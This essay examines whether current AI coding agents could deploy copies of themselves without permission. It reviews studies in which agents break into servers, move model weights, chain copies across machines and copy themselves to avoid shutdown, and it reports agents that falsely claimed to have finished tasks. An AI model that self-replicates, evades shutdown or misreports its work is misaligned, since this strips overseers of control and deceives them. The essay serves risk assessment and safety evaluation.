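# Is the coding ability of current AI agents enough for them to deploy themselves without permission?

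## What self-deployment means and why coding skill might be enough

In writing about AI risk, self-deployment means that an AI agent sets up and keeps running a copy of itself, or of another model, on machines that nobody authorised it to use. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools such as a command line, so that it can act over many steps. The worry predates current agents. An early evaluation from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, named the wider ability "autonomous replication and adaptation". The paper, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), used the phrase for agents that can gather resources, copy themselves and cope with obstacles nobody prepared them for.

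According to a November 2024 METR post (copied on Longterm Wiki), 27 nations at the AI Seoul Summit named autonomous replication among the capabilities that could pose severe risks. By then, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had written tests for it into their safety frameworks. The concern is that a developer can monitor, restrict and switch off a model on its own servers, but not copies running elsewhere. Kinniment and colleagues argue that anyone assessing such a system would have to consider what it might do with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies. The copies could spend money on more copies or train themselves further, and even crude crimes such as blackmail could do serious harm at that scale.

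Since then agents have become good at software, which they now routinely write, install and repair. Scientific American reported that in 2026 an agent running on OpenAI's models left its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. This raises the question of whether skill at software is now all an agent needs to deploy itself.

### An ordinary deployment

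Suppose an engineer at a small firm wants a language model to sort customer emails. She logs in to the firm's account with a cloud company and rents a server with a graphics processor powerful enough for the job. She downloads the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, and installs software for inference, which means running the trained model to produce output. When she sends a test email, she gets garbled text back, finds that two software libraries have mismatched versions, and fixes them. Anyone who has the weights can do this, including someone who stole them.

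A model on its own only turns text into text. To make it an agent, a developer adds a harness, the program around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Kinniment and colleagues, who call the harness a scaffolding program, describe a cycle in which it sends the model a goal and a list of available actions. The model writes out its next action, such as a shell command. The harness executes the action on a computer, adds the result to a running record and sends the record back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model returns an answer or the run meets a stopping condition. The model's weights and the harness can be on different machines, and different companies often run them.

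The engineer's work continues after the launch. She sets up an alert for when the model stops responding and writes a short script that restarts everything after a crash. One Sunday night the server runs out of memory and the process crashes. The script restarts it, and on Monday she reads the log and lowers the number of emails the model handles at once. Over the following months she pays the bills, renews an expired password and moves the system when the cloud company retires that type of server.

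### What counts as self-deployment

If the firm's coding agent had done all of this at the engineer's request, it would still be ordinary deployment. Self-deployment begins when an agent leaves a model running somewhere that the people responsible for the agent, or for the machine, never allowed. This includes running the model on a server the agent rented with money it had earned. The cloud company would have consented in a sense, but it would believe it was dealing with a person, and the agent's operators would have agreed to nothing.

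In 2026 the press described several different events as "rogue AI". In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) distinguishes breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Breaking in and breaking out had happened by October, when he wrote. Full escape and insider infiltration were still hypothetical, though "perhaps nearby". He fears that people who blur the four will overreact in some ways and underreact in others.

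Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to a system, by technical means or by trickery. Breaking out means getting past the limits of an environment that was supposed to contain the agent. An agent can do both without leaving a running model behind, in which case it stops when its operators end the session, however much damage it has done. After self-deployment, as after full escape or insider infiltration, ending the original session is not enough to stop the agent. An agent may get a machine to run on by breaking in, but it can also deploy itself on a server it rents with a payment card it was given for something else.

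A person deliberately releasing a worm is another separate case. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Import AI (2026) describes a prototype, built by researchers at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and ServiceNow, that runs language models on the computers it has taken over and uses them to work out how to reach the next one. According to the researchers' own account on the site CleverHans, they wrote the worm, designed the contained environment in which they tested it, and keep the code in a restricted repository while they set up a process for vetted researchers to request it. Their result is strong evidence that a model can sustain itself on captured hardware once somebody has built the right harness, but poor evidence that an agent busy with other work would build such a harness unasked, since people supplied the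 design, the aim and the launch. In an intermediate case, a person tells a general-purpose agent to copy itself and then walks away. Because the agent does the work, its success would show what agents can do, but not what they do unprompted.

Self-deployment differs from two related terms. METR's 2024 post, in the copy at Longterm Wiki, uses "rogue" for agents that no human or human organisation controls. "Rogue deployment" comes from Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* and now covers agents that run without the knowledge or permission of the people responsible for them, including inside an AI company. If an employee secretly starts a model on the company's machines, that is a rogue deployment, but the model has not deployed itself.

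### Four routes

An agent could copy a closed model's weights out of the developer's systems and start the model on outside machines. An open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, could copy itself by downloading them to a new machine. A harness could move without the weights and buy inference over the internet from a company that runs a model on its own hardware. Agents could also start unapproved copies inside a developer's cluster. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) lists this among the dangers of letting agents do AI research.

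The routes differ in how much data has to be moved. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up a terabyte, which would take more than two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The text files that hold a particular agent's instructions and memory may total only a few dozen kilobytes and can be sent almost instantly, but a harness that buys inference depends on a seller who can close the account. Copies inside the developer's cluster don't need an outside network or their own money, but they run on hardware that belongs to the people most likely to look for them.

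Escape from a developer is therefore only one of the four routes. The original definition of autonomous replication and adaptation does not require a system to be able to extract its own weights, because Kinniment and colleagues wanted a threshold that would still be informative if somebody leaked or stole them. Good security around closed weights lowers the risk along one route but does not affect the open-weight route.

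### The argument and its gap

The case for thinking that coding skill is enough is short.

1. Putting a model on a machine and keeping it running is ordinary software work.
2. Current agents do ordinary software work.
3. So current agents could deploy themselves.

There are good reasons to accept this argument. The engineer's week of work required no research or secret knowledge. The tools she used come with public instructions, and their makers have spent years simplifying them. Model weights are ordinary files, so an agent that can install some model on a server can install a copy of itself with the same commands. Current agents clearly have the relevant skill, since they can install a package, read the error message and try again. How reliably they can keep this up over days has to be measured.

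The engineer had permission to download the weights, and her employer had a verified cloud account with a payment card on file. Her manager had asked for the deployment, and nobody was trying to switch it off. When people call deployment ordinary software work, they mean the work that remains once all this is in place, and an agent acting without permission may have none of it.

METR's definition has always covered more than software work. Kinniment and colleagues count a system as capable of autonomous replication and adaptation to the extent that it can do four things by itself: make money, for example by freelance work or cybercrime; turn money or other resources into more computing power; install its weights and scaffolding on new systems and improve itself; and notice when a strategy is failing and switch to another. Their 2023 list does not mention surviving people's attempts to remove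 the system. METR's later post, as copied at Longterm Wiki, includes evading shutdown in its one-line summary of the term. Any assessment of real deployments has to include it too, because the machines have owners who may try to remove the system.

### Six conditions

Taken apart in this way, self-deployment requires six things to be true of the same case.

- There is a model to run: weights that the agent can reach, or a seller of inference that will serve it.
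- There are machines to run it on, and money to pay for them unless the agent uses somebody else's.
- The agent installs the model and harness and gets them working.
- It keeps them working through crashes, full disks, expired passwords and changed software.
- The copy survives attempts to remove it by the machine's owner, the cloud company, the developer or the police.
- An attempt takes place at all.

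All six conditions must hold, so the probability of self-deployment is the product of each condition's chance of holding, given that the ones before it do. That product can't exceed its smallest factor. If, for illustration, each chance were one half, the product would be 1 in 64. If coding ability then became perfect, so that installation and upkeep always succeeded, the product would rise fourfold, to 1 in 16. Coding skill could raise it further only by making the other four conditions more likely, so it matters a great deal how much coding skill helps with them.

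Coding skill gets an agent part of the way to obtaining a model to run. Any competent agent can easily download an open-weight model, and making one run on cheaper hardware is a programming task. Closed weights are protected by access controls. Getting past those takes hacking skill, which builds on coding skill but isn't the same thing, and success also depends on how well the company has defended the weights. Coding skill isn't enough if the agent can't get access to the weights through any machine it can reach.

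Coding skill helps less clearly with getting money and machines. An agent that programs well could in principle earn money by selling code, and the prototype worm shows that a different software skill can capture hardware without paying for it. But banks and cloud providers check a customer's identity before opening an account, and they ask for a passport or a company registration, which programming skill does not provide. It might help an agent find a provider that does not ask for these documents, or use an account that someone else has already opened.

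An agent's survival depends partly on good engineering, such as keeping a spare copy in a second place, and partly on how soon somebody notices it, whether they care, and what they have the power to switch off. Very simple programs can last a long time when nobody tries to remove every copy. In a conversation that AIhub (2026) published in November, the computer scientist Tom Dietterich said he believed that some old computer viruses had never completely disappeared from the internet. Agents would find it somewhat harder to go unnoticed. An old virus uses so little of its host's resources that the owner may never look for it, whereas a large language model keeps expensive processors busy or runs up a bill with a company that sells inference, and people check both.

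Of the conditions for self-deployment, whether an agent makes an attempt is logically the least related to coding skill, but in practice the same training may shape both. The podcast host Robert Wiblin, discussing a METR report on rogue deployments inside AI companies, says that companies reward models for solving problems very aggressively, or more exactly for convincing their trainers that they have solved them. More computing power helps with most problems, so on his account an agent could start an unapproved copy of itself without any wish for freedom or survival. It would need only a hard task and a habit of using whatever is within reach. This mechanism is plausible, but how often it leads to self-deployment is an empirical question that can't be answered from a habit of cheating on tests.

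Which conditions matter most also depends on the route. Inside a developer's cluster, the weights and processors are already there, so success depends almost entirely on whether an agent makes the attempt and whether anyone notices. Outside the cluster, an open-weight model's weights are easy to get, but the agent has serious difficulty finding hardware to run them. A harness that buys inference can run on any cheap server, so its main difficulty is paying for the model.

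### Capability, opportunity and propensity

The six conditions involve an agent's capability, opportunity and propensity. Capability is what the agent could do in given circumstances if it tried. Opportunity is what those circumstances make available to it, such as network access, passwords, a payment card or a file of model weights on another machine. Propensity is how likely the agent is to try. Installation and upkeep depend mainly on capability. The supply of models, money and machines depends largely on opportunity, although a capable agent can create some opportunities itself. Survival depends on the agent's capability relative to that of the people trying to remove it.

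Tests usually isolate one of three things: skill, opportunity or inclination. The 2023 evaluation measured skill and set inclination aside. Human overseers even rewrote the model's refusals so that the run could continue. This is a reasonable way to find out what an agent can do, but a high score doesn't show whether an agent in ordinary use would try. Similarly, if an agent has never tried to copy itself, it may lack the skill, the opportunity or the inclination, and we can't tell which from its record.

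Opportunity gets the least attention of the three and may be changing the fastest. Two copies of the same agent can code equally well, but if one can only read a folder of code and the other holds its firm's cloud credentials and can start servers, the second has already half solved the problem of getting machines and money. Firms grant such credentials because an agent that can deploy software is worth more than one that can only suggest it, and they have more reason to do so as agents get better at coding. This indirect effect of coding skill could matter more than the direct one.

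Even a small propensity for self-deployment matters when agents are run many times. If agents tried to deploy themselves in one run out of a million, and companies started ten million runs in a month, there would be about ten attempts that month, and only one would need to succeed.

### What the claim has to mean

The claim "Coding ability is enough for self-deployment in the near term, and the risk is realistic" can be true or false depending on how one defines its vague terms, so those terms need definitions before any evidence can count for or against it.

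The useful reading of "enough" is that an agent with the tools, network access and permissions that working agents commonly have could get through every step of deploying itself without a human accomplice and without anyone preparing a step for it. If "enough" meant that coding ability alone would do, the claim would be false, since no skill will help an agent on a machine with no network and no weights. The claim would be close to trivial if the agent were given the weights, the server and the password. The agent should also be the best one that somebody could build from current models. Kinniment and colleagues warn that their tests of particular agents don't set an upper limit on the risk from the underlying model, because a better harness or further training could produce a stronger agent from the same weights.

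The definition should also include a minimum duration, because a copy that answers one prompt and then stops has been little more than installed. A week is an arbitrary but defensible minimum, since it is long enough for something to crash, for prepaid credit to run down and for a complaint to reach the cloud company. An agent that keeps one unauthorised copy running for a week has deployed itself, even if it never makes another. Whether the copy makes further copies is a separate and harder matter. A population of copies grows only if its reproduction number, the average number of new working copies that each copy makes before somebody removes it, stays above one.

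Self-deployment should count as "realistic" if it could succeed against current ordinary defences, with identity checks switched on and staff reading their alerts, often enough that one would expect at least one case given the number of agents in use. An agent doesn't have to be reliable to meet this standard. One that fails 99 times in 100 is useless as an employee, but it is still a realistic risk if there are many attempts and the failures go unnoticed. If the first failure alerts the security team, the agent may never get a second try.

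"Near-term" here means the next one to two years, roughly to the end of 2028, which covers today's models and the next few generations. Some forecasts look much less far ahead. Vermes, in *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*, quotes METR's expectation in 2026 that the plausible robustness of rogue deployments would "increase substantially in the coming months". Robustness here means how well such a deployment would hold out, so the forecast is more about survival than installation, and it doesn't estimate how much more improvement is needed.

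Under these definitions, the claim is that before the end of 2028 an agent will probably put a model on a machine without permission and keep it running there for a week, without human help and with the usual defences in place. The agent would be built from generally available models and have no more access than working agents commonly have.

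## Testing the separate engineering skills

Most assessors have divided self-deployment into tasks small enough for a closed environment and scored agents on each task separately. No responsible assessor would run the most direct test, which would be to give an agent ordinary permissions, leave it connected to the internet and check a week later whether it had a copy of itself running somewhere.

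### Dividing the job into tasks

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025), a large benchmark of this kind, takes its tasks from a version of fault tree analysis, which safety engineers use to study accidents. The engineers write the accident at the top of a page and list underneath it everything that would have to happen first. They break down each item in the same way until they reach events they can measure. Some branches join with an "and", because a running copy needs a model, a machine and a working installation. Others join with an "or", because an agent that can use its employer's cloud account does not need to earn money.

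An assessor turns each event at the bottom of the tree into a task by writing instructions, preparing a machine, deciding which files and passwords the agent gets, and defining success. In an installation task, for example, the agent might succeed if the new copy answers a test message within two hours. A harder version might leave out a file or add a security measure.

Scores on such tasks are better evidence that an agent can't deploy itself than that it can. An agent that keeps failing at a step every route requires probably can't deploy itself, however well it does on other tasks. Failing to copy closed weights out of a company doesn't show this, because some routes don't require it. A failure also counts only if the agent was trying and had a harness good enough to bring out what the model can do.

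Passing every task in the AI Security Institute's benchmark would not show that an agent could do the whole job, and the institute does not claim that it would. The assessor prepares the starting point of each task, whereas in a real attempt the agent would have to produce each one itself. For example, in the fifth hour it would still need the login key it created in the first. It would also have to work out which step came next and notice if an earlier step had gone wrong without any obvious sign.

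### What agents could do in 2023

In an early evaluation at METR, Kinniment and colleagues tested four agents, three running on versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude 1.3. They chose twelve tasks that they considered easier than replicating in the real world, so an agent that could replicate should have solved most of them. The agents often failed to open accounts with web services, so the researchers supplied the accounts for most tasks to keep this one weakness from affecting every result. Each agent tried each task once, and a person marked the run as complete, partially complete or not complete.

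Nine of the 48 runs were complete, and they covered only four tasks. All four agents found a password in a file system. Two made a phone call through a web service, two looked up an election figure on Wikipedia, and one listed the BBC's most-read articles.

No agent completed any of the tasks that resemble deployment. One of these was to install GPT-J, a small open-weight model, on a rented server and confirm that it could generate text. The best attempt got as far as renting a large server and downloading some relevant code. Another agent failed to save the key file for its server. Another task was to write a script that would restart the agent's own harness after a crash. Two agents never started the scheduling service the script needed, and one got stuck trying to contact a hosting company's support desk. The fourth guessed wrongly where the harness was stored, then tried to test its script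 by stopping the harness. It would have shut itself down if the harness had not been on a different machine.

Kinniment and colleagues concluded that their agents were far from capable of autonomous replication and adaptation. That result is more than three years out of date as a measure of what agents can do, but the errors still give a good idea of what deployment demands. Agents blamed their passwords for faults in their code, invented results, and repeated failing commands in a loop. When they handed part of a job to a helper agent, they often left out the login details it would need. A set of separate tasks can easily miss this kind of failure.

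The tests could not rule out success by the next generation of models. Kinniment and colleagues found that the released version of GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than a pre-release version. OpenAI had trained the released version further to be helpful and harmless, not to replicate. The comparison is loose because the pre-release model could hold less text at a time and had a slightly different harness, but it suggests that developers can improve the skills needed for self-deployment without intending to.

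### Where the models of early 2025 failed

RepliBench is broader, with 20 task families in four domains. The Institute reports 86 individual tasks, but also gives the number as 65 in its own summary. It tested seven leading models in a sealed environment and, where it could, simulated outside services such as cloud providers and payment processors.

| Domain | Example of a task | How the models did |
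|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Move a model's weights to another server despite security measures of varying strength | Struggled against the more realistic defences |
| Replicating onto compute | Set up a copy on another machine that can then do the same task itself | Weak |
| Obtaining resources | Open a cloud account, with simulated email and text-message verification | Strong on providers' websites and cryptocurrency payments, but failed the identity check |
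| Persistence | Build a system for controlling a network of machines to a fixed specification | Weak |

The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a pass@10 score above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and above 50% on nine families for the hardest versions of the tasks. Pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten attempts at a task succeeds.

The AI Security Institute reports that the models struggled in particular with identity checks, realistic defences around model weights, and setting up a robust and persistent deployment from scratch. The last of these is software work. The models could choose and pay for a server of the right size, but they had trouble building a lasting deployment on it. In early 2025, agents were therefore still unreliable at some of the engineering assumed in the simple argument for self-deployment. Their success at buying servers is also weaker evidence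 than it looks, because the cloud provider was simulated and didn't check for fraud.

Some of the low scores may have had little to do with skill. The Institute saw models declare a task finished when they had done nothing, refuse to continue after noticing that they were in a simulation, and skip parts of a task that seemed ethically dubious. Others stopped early despite instructions to continue. A refusal in a test is somewhat reassuring if the same model would also refuse in real use. But an assessor can't infer from it what the model could do if somebody trained the refusals away, or if a real deployment looked less like a test.

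Scores have risen since. The Institute's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 put the best models' success rate on its self-replication evaluations at about 60%, compared with about 5% for models from 2023. Today's agents are newer still, so the early 2025 failures in the table should not be taken as current limits. SOCK, a smaller benchmark from later in 2025, grades a model's ability to make a copy separately from the copy's ability to persist. This separation is sensible because the RepliBench models were much better at getting a server than at staying on one.

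### What a pass@10 score means

It is easy to read "above 50% on 15 of 20 families" as saying that the model usually succeeded at three quarters of the work. The actual success rate may have been far lower. Suppose that every attempt at a task has the same probability *p* of succeeding, and that the attempts are independent. All ten fail with probability (1 − *p*)^10, so

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − *p*)^10.

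Setting this to 50% and solving for *p* gives 1 − 0.5^(1/10), or about 6.7%. An agent can therefore reach the 50% threshold on a task that it fails in about fourteen of every fifteen attempts. A single-attempt success rate of 10% gives a pass@10 of 65%, and a rate of 25% gives 94%.

The conversion is less certain for a family of tasks, because the score is an average across tasks. A family scores 50% if every attempt at every task has a 6.7% chance of success. It also scores 50% if the agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half, in which case half of all single attempts succeed. Without the results for individual tasks, a pass@10 of 50% could correspond to any single-attempt success rate from about 7% to 50%.

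Pass@10 is a fair guide when the agent can safely retry. If an installation fails on a machine that nobody is watching, for example, the agent can delete the files and start again. The single-attempt rate is a better guide when a failure has lasting consequences, such as a failed login that locks the account or alerts somebody. Retrying also requires the agent to recognise its failures. In a test, the assessor checks all ten attempts, but an agent on its own has to check its own work, and some of the RepliBench models reported success without having done anything.

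Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 15 of the 20 task families, but that count does not show how close a model is to self-deployment. The five it failed might include something that every route needs, or they might be steps that an agent with good access could skip.

### Copying onto a machine already supplied

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University in Shanghai reported much more striking results in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, using models weaker than the leading ones of the time. They told agents built on two open-weight models to replicate themselves on the local device. The agent running on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct left a separate working copy in nine of ten trials, and the one running on Meta's Llama 3.1-70B-Instruct did so in five, giving single-attempt success rates of 90% and 50%.

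In the counted trials, the agents' weights and harness were in their starting folder, and the computer had enough graphics processors to run two copies at once, so the agents did not have to get onto another machine. In some initial trials, the researchers also saw an agent copy itself between two computers on a local network.

A larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), gave 32 models a harder task, with ten trials each. The agent received a password for a simplified imitation of a cloud provider's login service. It had to use the password to obtain a second container, a sealed-off compartment on the same physical server, then move its files there and start both the model and the harness. The researchers provided launch scripts but no list of steps, and they deliberately left some necessary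 packages off the list of software to install. A trial succeeded if the copy was running and replied to a greeting. The larger models had two hours and the others had 40 minutes.

Eleven of the 32 systems replicated themselves at least once in ten trials. The best two, built on Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, succeeded seven times out of ten. This count works like pass@10, so the 11 systems counted as able to self-replicate include some that usually fail. The count may also miss some systems that can self-replicate, because a system with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten trials about 35% of the time.

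Pan and colleagues also compared the results with the models' scores on LiveBench, a general test of language models. Successful replication had a correlation of 0.70 with the coding score, 0.71 with the language score, and 0.69 with the average over all subjects. With only 32 systems, the differences between these correlations are too small to be meaningful. Models that are better at coding replicate more often, but in these data coding ability predicts replication no better than general ability does.

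The significance of the Fudan studies is disputed. On a sceptical reading, the agents did little more than follow an instruction to copy a folder, run the scripts inside it and read the error messages, all of which they were already known to do well. They also fell well short of METR's definition of autonomous replication and adaptation, since the task did not require them to earn money, buy computing power or improve themselves.

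Besides the copying, the agents had to work out, without being told, what they consisted of and in what order to start the parts, and some never did. In three of its ten trials in the 2024 study, the Llama agent did not know how to replicate itself. For example, it could fail to see that a copy needs a running model, or start a dummy server in place of one. Another run failed when the agent suspected a conflict between programs and shut down the model server it was running on. The successful agents in the 2025 study began with vague plans and filled in the details as they explored the machine.

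It is harder to explain why these models succeeded when OpenAI and Google DeepMind had found little ability to replicate in stronger ones. Pan and colleagues think the earlier evaluators used harnesses that failed to bring out what their models could do. Their own harness made the model plan three steps ahead and write down, at each step, what it had learned and what was still missing. But the Fudan task was also easier in some respects. In METR's GPT-J task, for instance, the agent had to set up a cloud server and write some code, whereas the Fudan agents already had launch scripts. Running the Fudan harness on a bare machine without the scripts would help distinguish between the two explanations.

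In one of the most alarming scenarios, from the 2024 study, an agent copied itself to avoid being shut down, but only because the researchers had added code that ordered it to replicate when it received the shutdown signal. They also got an agent to replicate and pass the same order to its copy, which shows that copies can make copies when told to. In some cases in the 2025 study, an agent working on an unrelated task found out that people meant to shut it down and copied itself without an explicit instruction. Those cases bear on agents' propensity to replicate, whereas the main trials, in which the researchers asked for replication outright, can only measure skill.

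These trials suggest that open-weight models from 2024 could already install themselves when researchers supplied the machine, password, files and scripts. Current agents would probably not find this difficult. However, replying to a greeting is much easier than running unattended for a week, and none of the trials tested whether an agent could obtain those resources itself.

### Success rates at OpenAI

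OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides more recent evidence by estimating how well coding agents handle real tasks from the company's own researchers. Between August and mid-October, agents' estimated success rate without human intervention was 79% on tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems and 25% on tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

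Serving a model means making it available to answer requests, which a self-deployed copy also has to do. The low figure is less reassuring about self-deployment than it seems, because starting one copy of a model seldom requires new serving code. Free serving software already exists, and the agent only has to install it, choose workable settings and fix whatever breaks. A company with hundreds of millions of users wants code that answers many requests at once, wastes as little of its expensive hardware as possible, and fits into a large system that other engineers are changing at the same time. When OpenAI described the agents that find and repair slowdowns in ChatGPT, it called the repair, rather than the diagnosis, the hard part. Code that works but runs 10% slower may be useless to such a company, while a rogue copy could still operate at half the normal speed.

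METR (2025) also found a gap between working code and acceptable code. On 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, early-2025 agents often wrote code that worked but that the projects could not use as it stood, because it lacked tests, was badly formatted or was of low general quality. METR concluded that automatic scoring may overstate how useful agents are in practice. This concern does not apply to self-deployment, because an agent working for itself has no reviewer to satisfy, and a messy script is good enough if it keeps the model running.

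OpenAI's 25% estimate for complex inference coding tasks covers only success without human intervention, so the other 75% can include work that an agent finished after a person stepped in. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) therefore misstates the result when it describes agents as failing 75% of these tasks. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, an earlier OpenAI report found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. A self-deploying agent would have no such help, so the unaided rate is the right one to use here, but it doesn't show that the agents were useless on the remaining tasks.

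The 25% also isn't directly comparable to a RepliBench score. If every serving task had a 25% chance of success on each independent attempt, ten attempts would raise the rate to 94%, far above the threshold for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If agents always solved a quarter of the tasks and never solved the others, the rate would stay at 25% after ten attempts. OpenAI's figure covers many different tasks, so the rate after ten attempts would presumably fall between 25% and 94%.

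Similar caution applies to the 79%. Monitoring a training run resembles part of maintaining a deployed copy, which includes noticing when the model stops responding. But an agent at OpenAI can succeed at monitoring by reporting a problem for someone else to fix. An agent maintaining its own copy would also have to fix the problem, possibly while the model it depends on is down.

Between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed unaided rose from 23% to 46%, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave agents, so the increase is not a reliable measure of growing ability. Researchers may have given agents harder tasks as their trust grew, which would hide some of the improvement. They may also have learned to pick tasks that suit agents, which would exaggerate it.

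How far the 25% success rate applies to self-deployment depends on the model. A small open-weight model can run on a single graphics processor with published software, so deploying it is much like the task in the Fudan trials. The largest models need many processors working together, and their developers write serving code for their own machines. An agent that obtained such a model's weights without that code would have to write its own for whatever hardware it could find. That task is much closer to the work at which OpenAI's agents succeeded only 25% of the time.

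## Testing the whole sequence from start to finish

An agent that can do each step of self-deployment separately may still fail to do them all in a row. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer can already complete many steps of replication but make mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman work at Anthropic. Their study is one of three from 2026 in which agents attempted most of the sequence in a single run.

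In a strict end-to-end test, the agent must complete every step itself, in sequence, in a single run. None of the three studies is quite that strict. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, chose the servers that its agents had to enter. The Toronto researchers wrote tools that did much of their worm's copying. Zhou and Freeman left the devices in their main test unlocked. But unlike the agents in the Fudan studies, all these agents had to get onto another machine without a password from the researchers and then build a working copy there.

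### Entering a server and leaving a copy there

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) describes the Palisade experiment. Each run used two isolated containers on a computer with powerful graphics processors. The agent started in one, alongside a set of model weights. The other contained a web application with a deliberate security flaw. In a single prompt, the researchers told the agent to break into the target server, find login details there and use them to install a full copy of the model and harness. The agent had to find the flaw, work out how to exploit it, and choose how to move the weights and start the model. A run succeeded if the new copy replied to a request.

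| Model driving the agent | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
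| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

The Qwen agents copied their own weights, but the Claude and GPT agents had no access to theirs, which Anthropic and OpenAI keep on company servers, so the researchers gave them the weights of Qwen3.5-122B to install. The 81% success rate for Opus 4.6 therefore measures how often it deployed another company's model. That still counts as self-deployment, but the installed model would be less capable than the agent that installed it. If Opus 4.6 started a chain of copies this way, Qwen3.5-122B would have to make the next copy, and it succeeded in only 19% of its own runs.

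The success rates exclude runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of its 82 runs and left a working copy in only 15% of the 82. Excluding refusals is reasonable for measuring skill, especially since Air and colleagues found that refusals were inconsistent and depended on how the prompt described the task. They tried 22 versions of the prompt and ran more than 1,000 experiments.

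Comparisons between the model families are rough. The Claude and GPT agents used a custom harness and did the whole job in one session, while the Qwen agents used publicly available coding harnesses and handed the installation to a second agent. The samples are also small. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of 36 runs, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 50%. Its tie with Qwen3.6-27B therefore shows only that a small open-weight model was in the same range. But the rise from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 is much too large to be chance, and those agents used the same harness.

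### Installation was harder than breaking in

Getting into the server was easier for the Claude models than completing the rest of the sequence. The counts below show how five of the models did at each stage, again excluding refusals.

| Model | Runs | Took control of the server | Moved the weights | Started the serving software | Copy replied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
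| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 26 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 34 | 29 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 | 16 |

Opus 4 took control of the server every time but then usually failed to move the weights, which came to about 119 gigabytes. Opus 4.5 could usually move them and start the serving software, but in 20 of 26 cases the model never responded. Opus 4.6 completed both stages in most runs. All of the improvement from 6% to 81% came after the break-in, in the kind of work the engineer at the small firm did with her server. Over nine months, the ability to deploy a model on a machine the agent had just taken over improved along with general engineering skill, which is good evidence for part of the simple argument.

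Qwen3.5-122B lost the most runs at the handover between its two agents. It controlled the server in 30 runs but started the second agent in only 15, and three of those second agents never found the model files. Air and colleagues attribute most of the later failures to agents running out of room for text or file transfers timing out, "rather than capability limits". That distinction is hard to accept here, because an agent working without help has to manage its own memory and notice when a transfer has stalled. But the explanation does suggest that a better harness could raise these success rates without a better model.

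The Toronto researchers Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the same difficulty in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, where their agent kept making syntax errors when it set up software on unfamiliar machines. They then wrote tools that package the worm's code, install what it needs and launch the new copy. With these tools, the agent left a running copy on 88% of the machines it had taken over. The language model still had to deal with problems the tools didn't cover, such as missing permissions or mismatched libraries.

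The 88% rate reflects both the model and a good deal of human engineering, so it is weak evidence of what a general-purpose coding agent could do with only a command line. The model was also small and dated from 2025. In the Palisade test, Opus 4.6 achieved a comparable rate without such tools, though on a simpler target.

### Copies that make more copies

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could repeat the process. They saved the state of a server on which an agent had installed a working copy, then had that copy attack a new server with a different flaw. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of these runs, and in 6% when the researchers repeated the procedure with a third server. The copies took control of the second server in 94% of runs, so most attempts again failed after the break-in.

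In their best-known demonstration, the researchers rented four machines, one each in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave one prompt to an agent running on Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian machine and did not intervene further. The agent broke into the American machine, copied its own weights and harness there, passed on the prompt and started the copy. That copy did the same to the machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to the machine in India. Each machine had a different security flaw. The whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy was ready to continue when the researchers stopped the experiment.

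The researchers made the task easier by giving the next target the same name on every machine, so no copy had to search for a victim, and by using four machines that each had a graphics processor large enough for the model. A single completed chain also shows only that such a chain is possible. In container tests where the agent had to launch its own successor, Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy in 2 of 32 runs and Qwen3.6-35B in 1 of 16.

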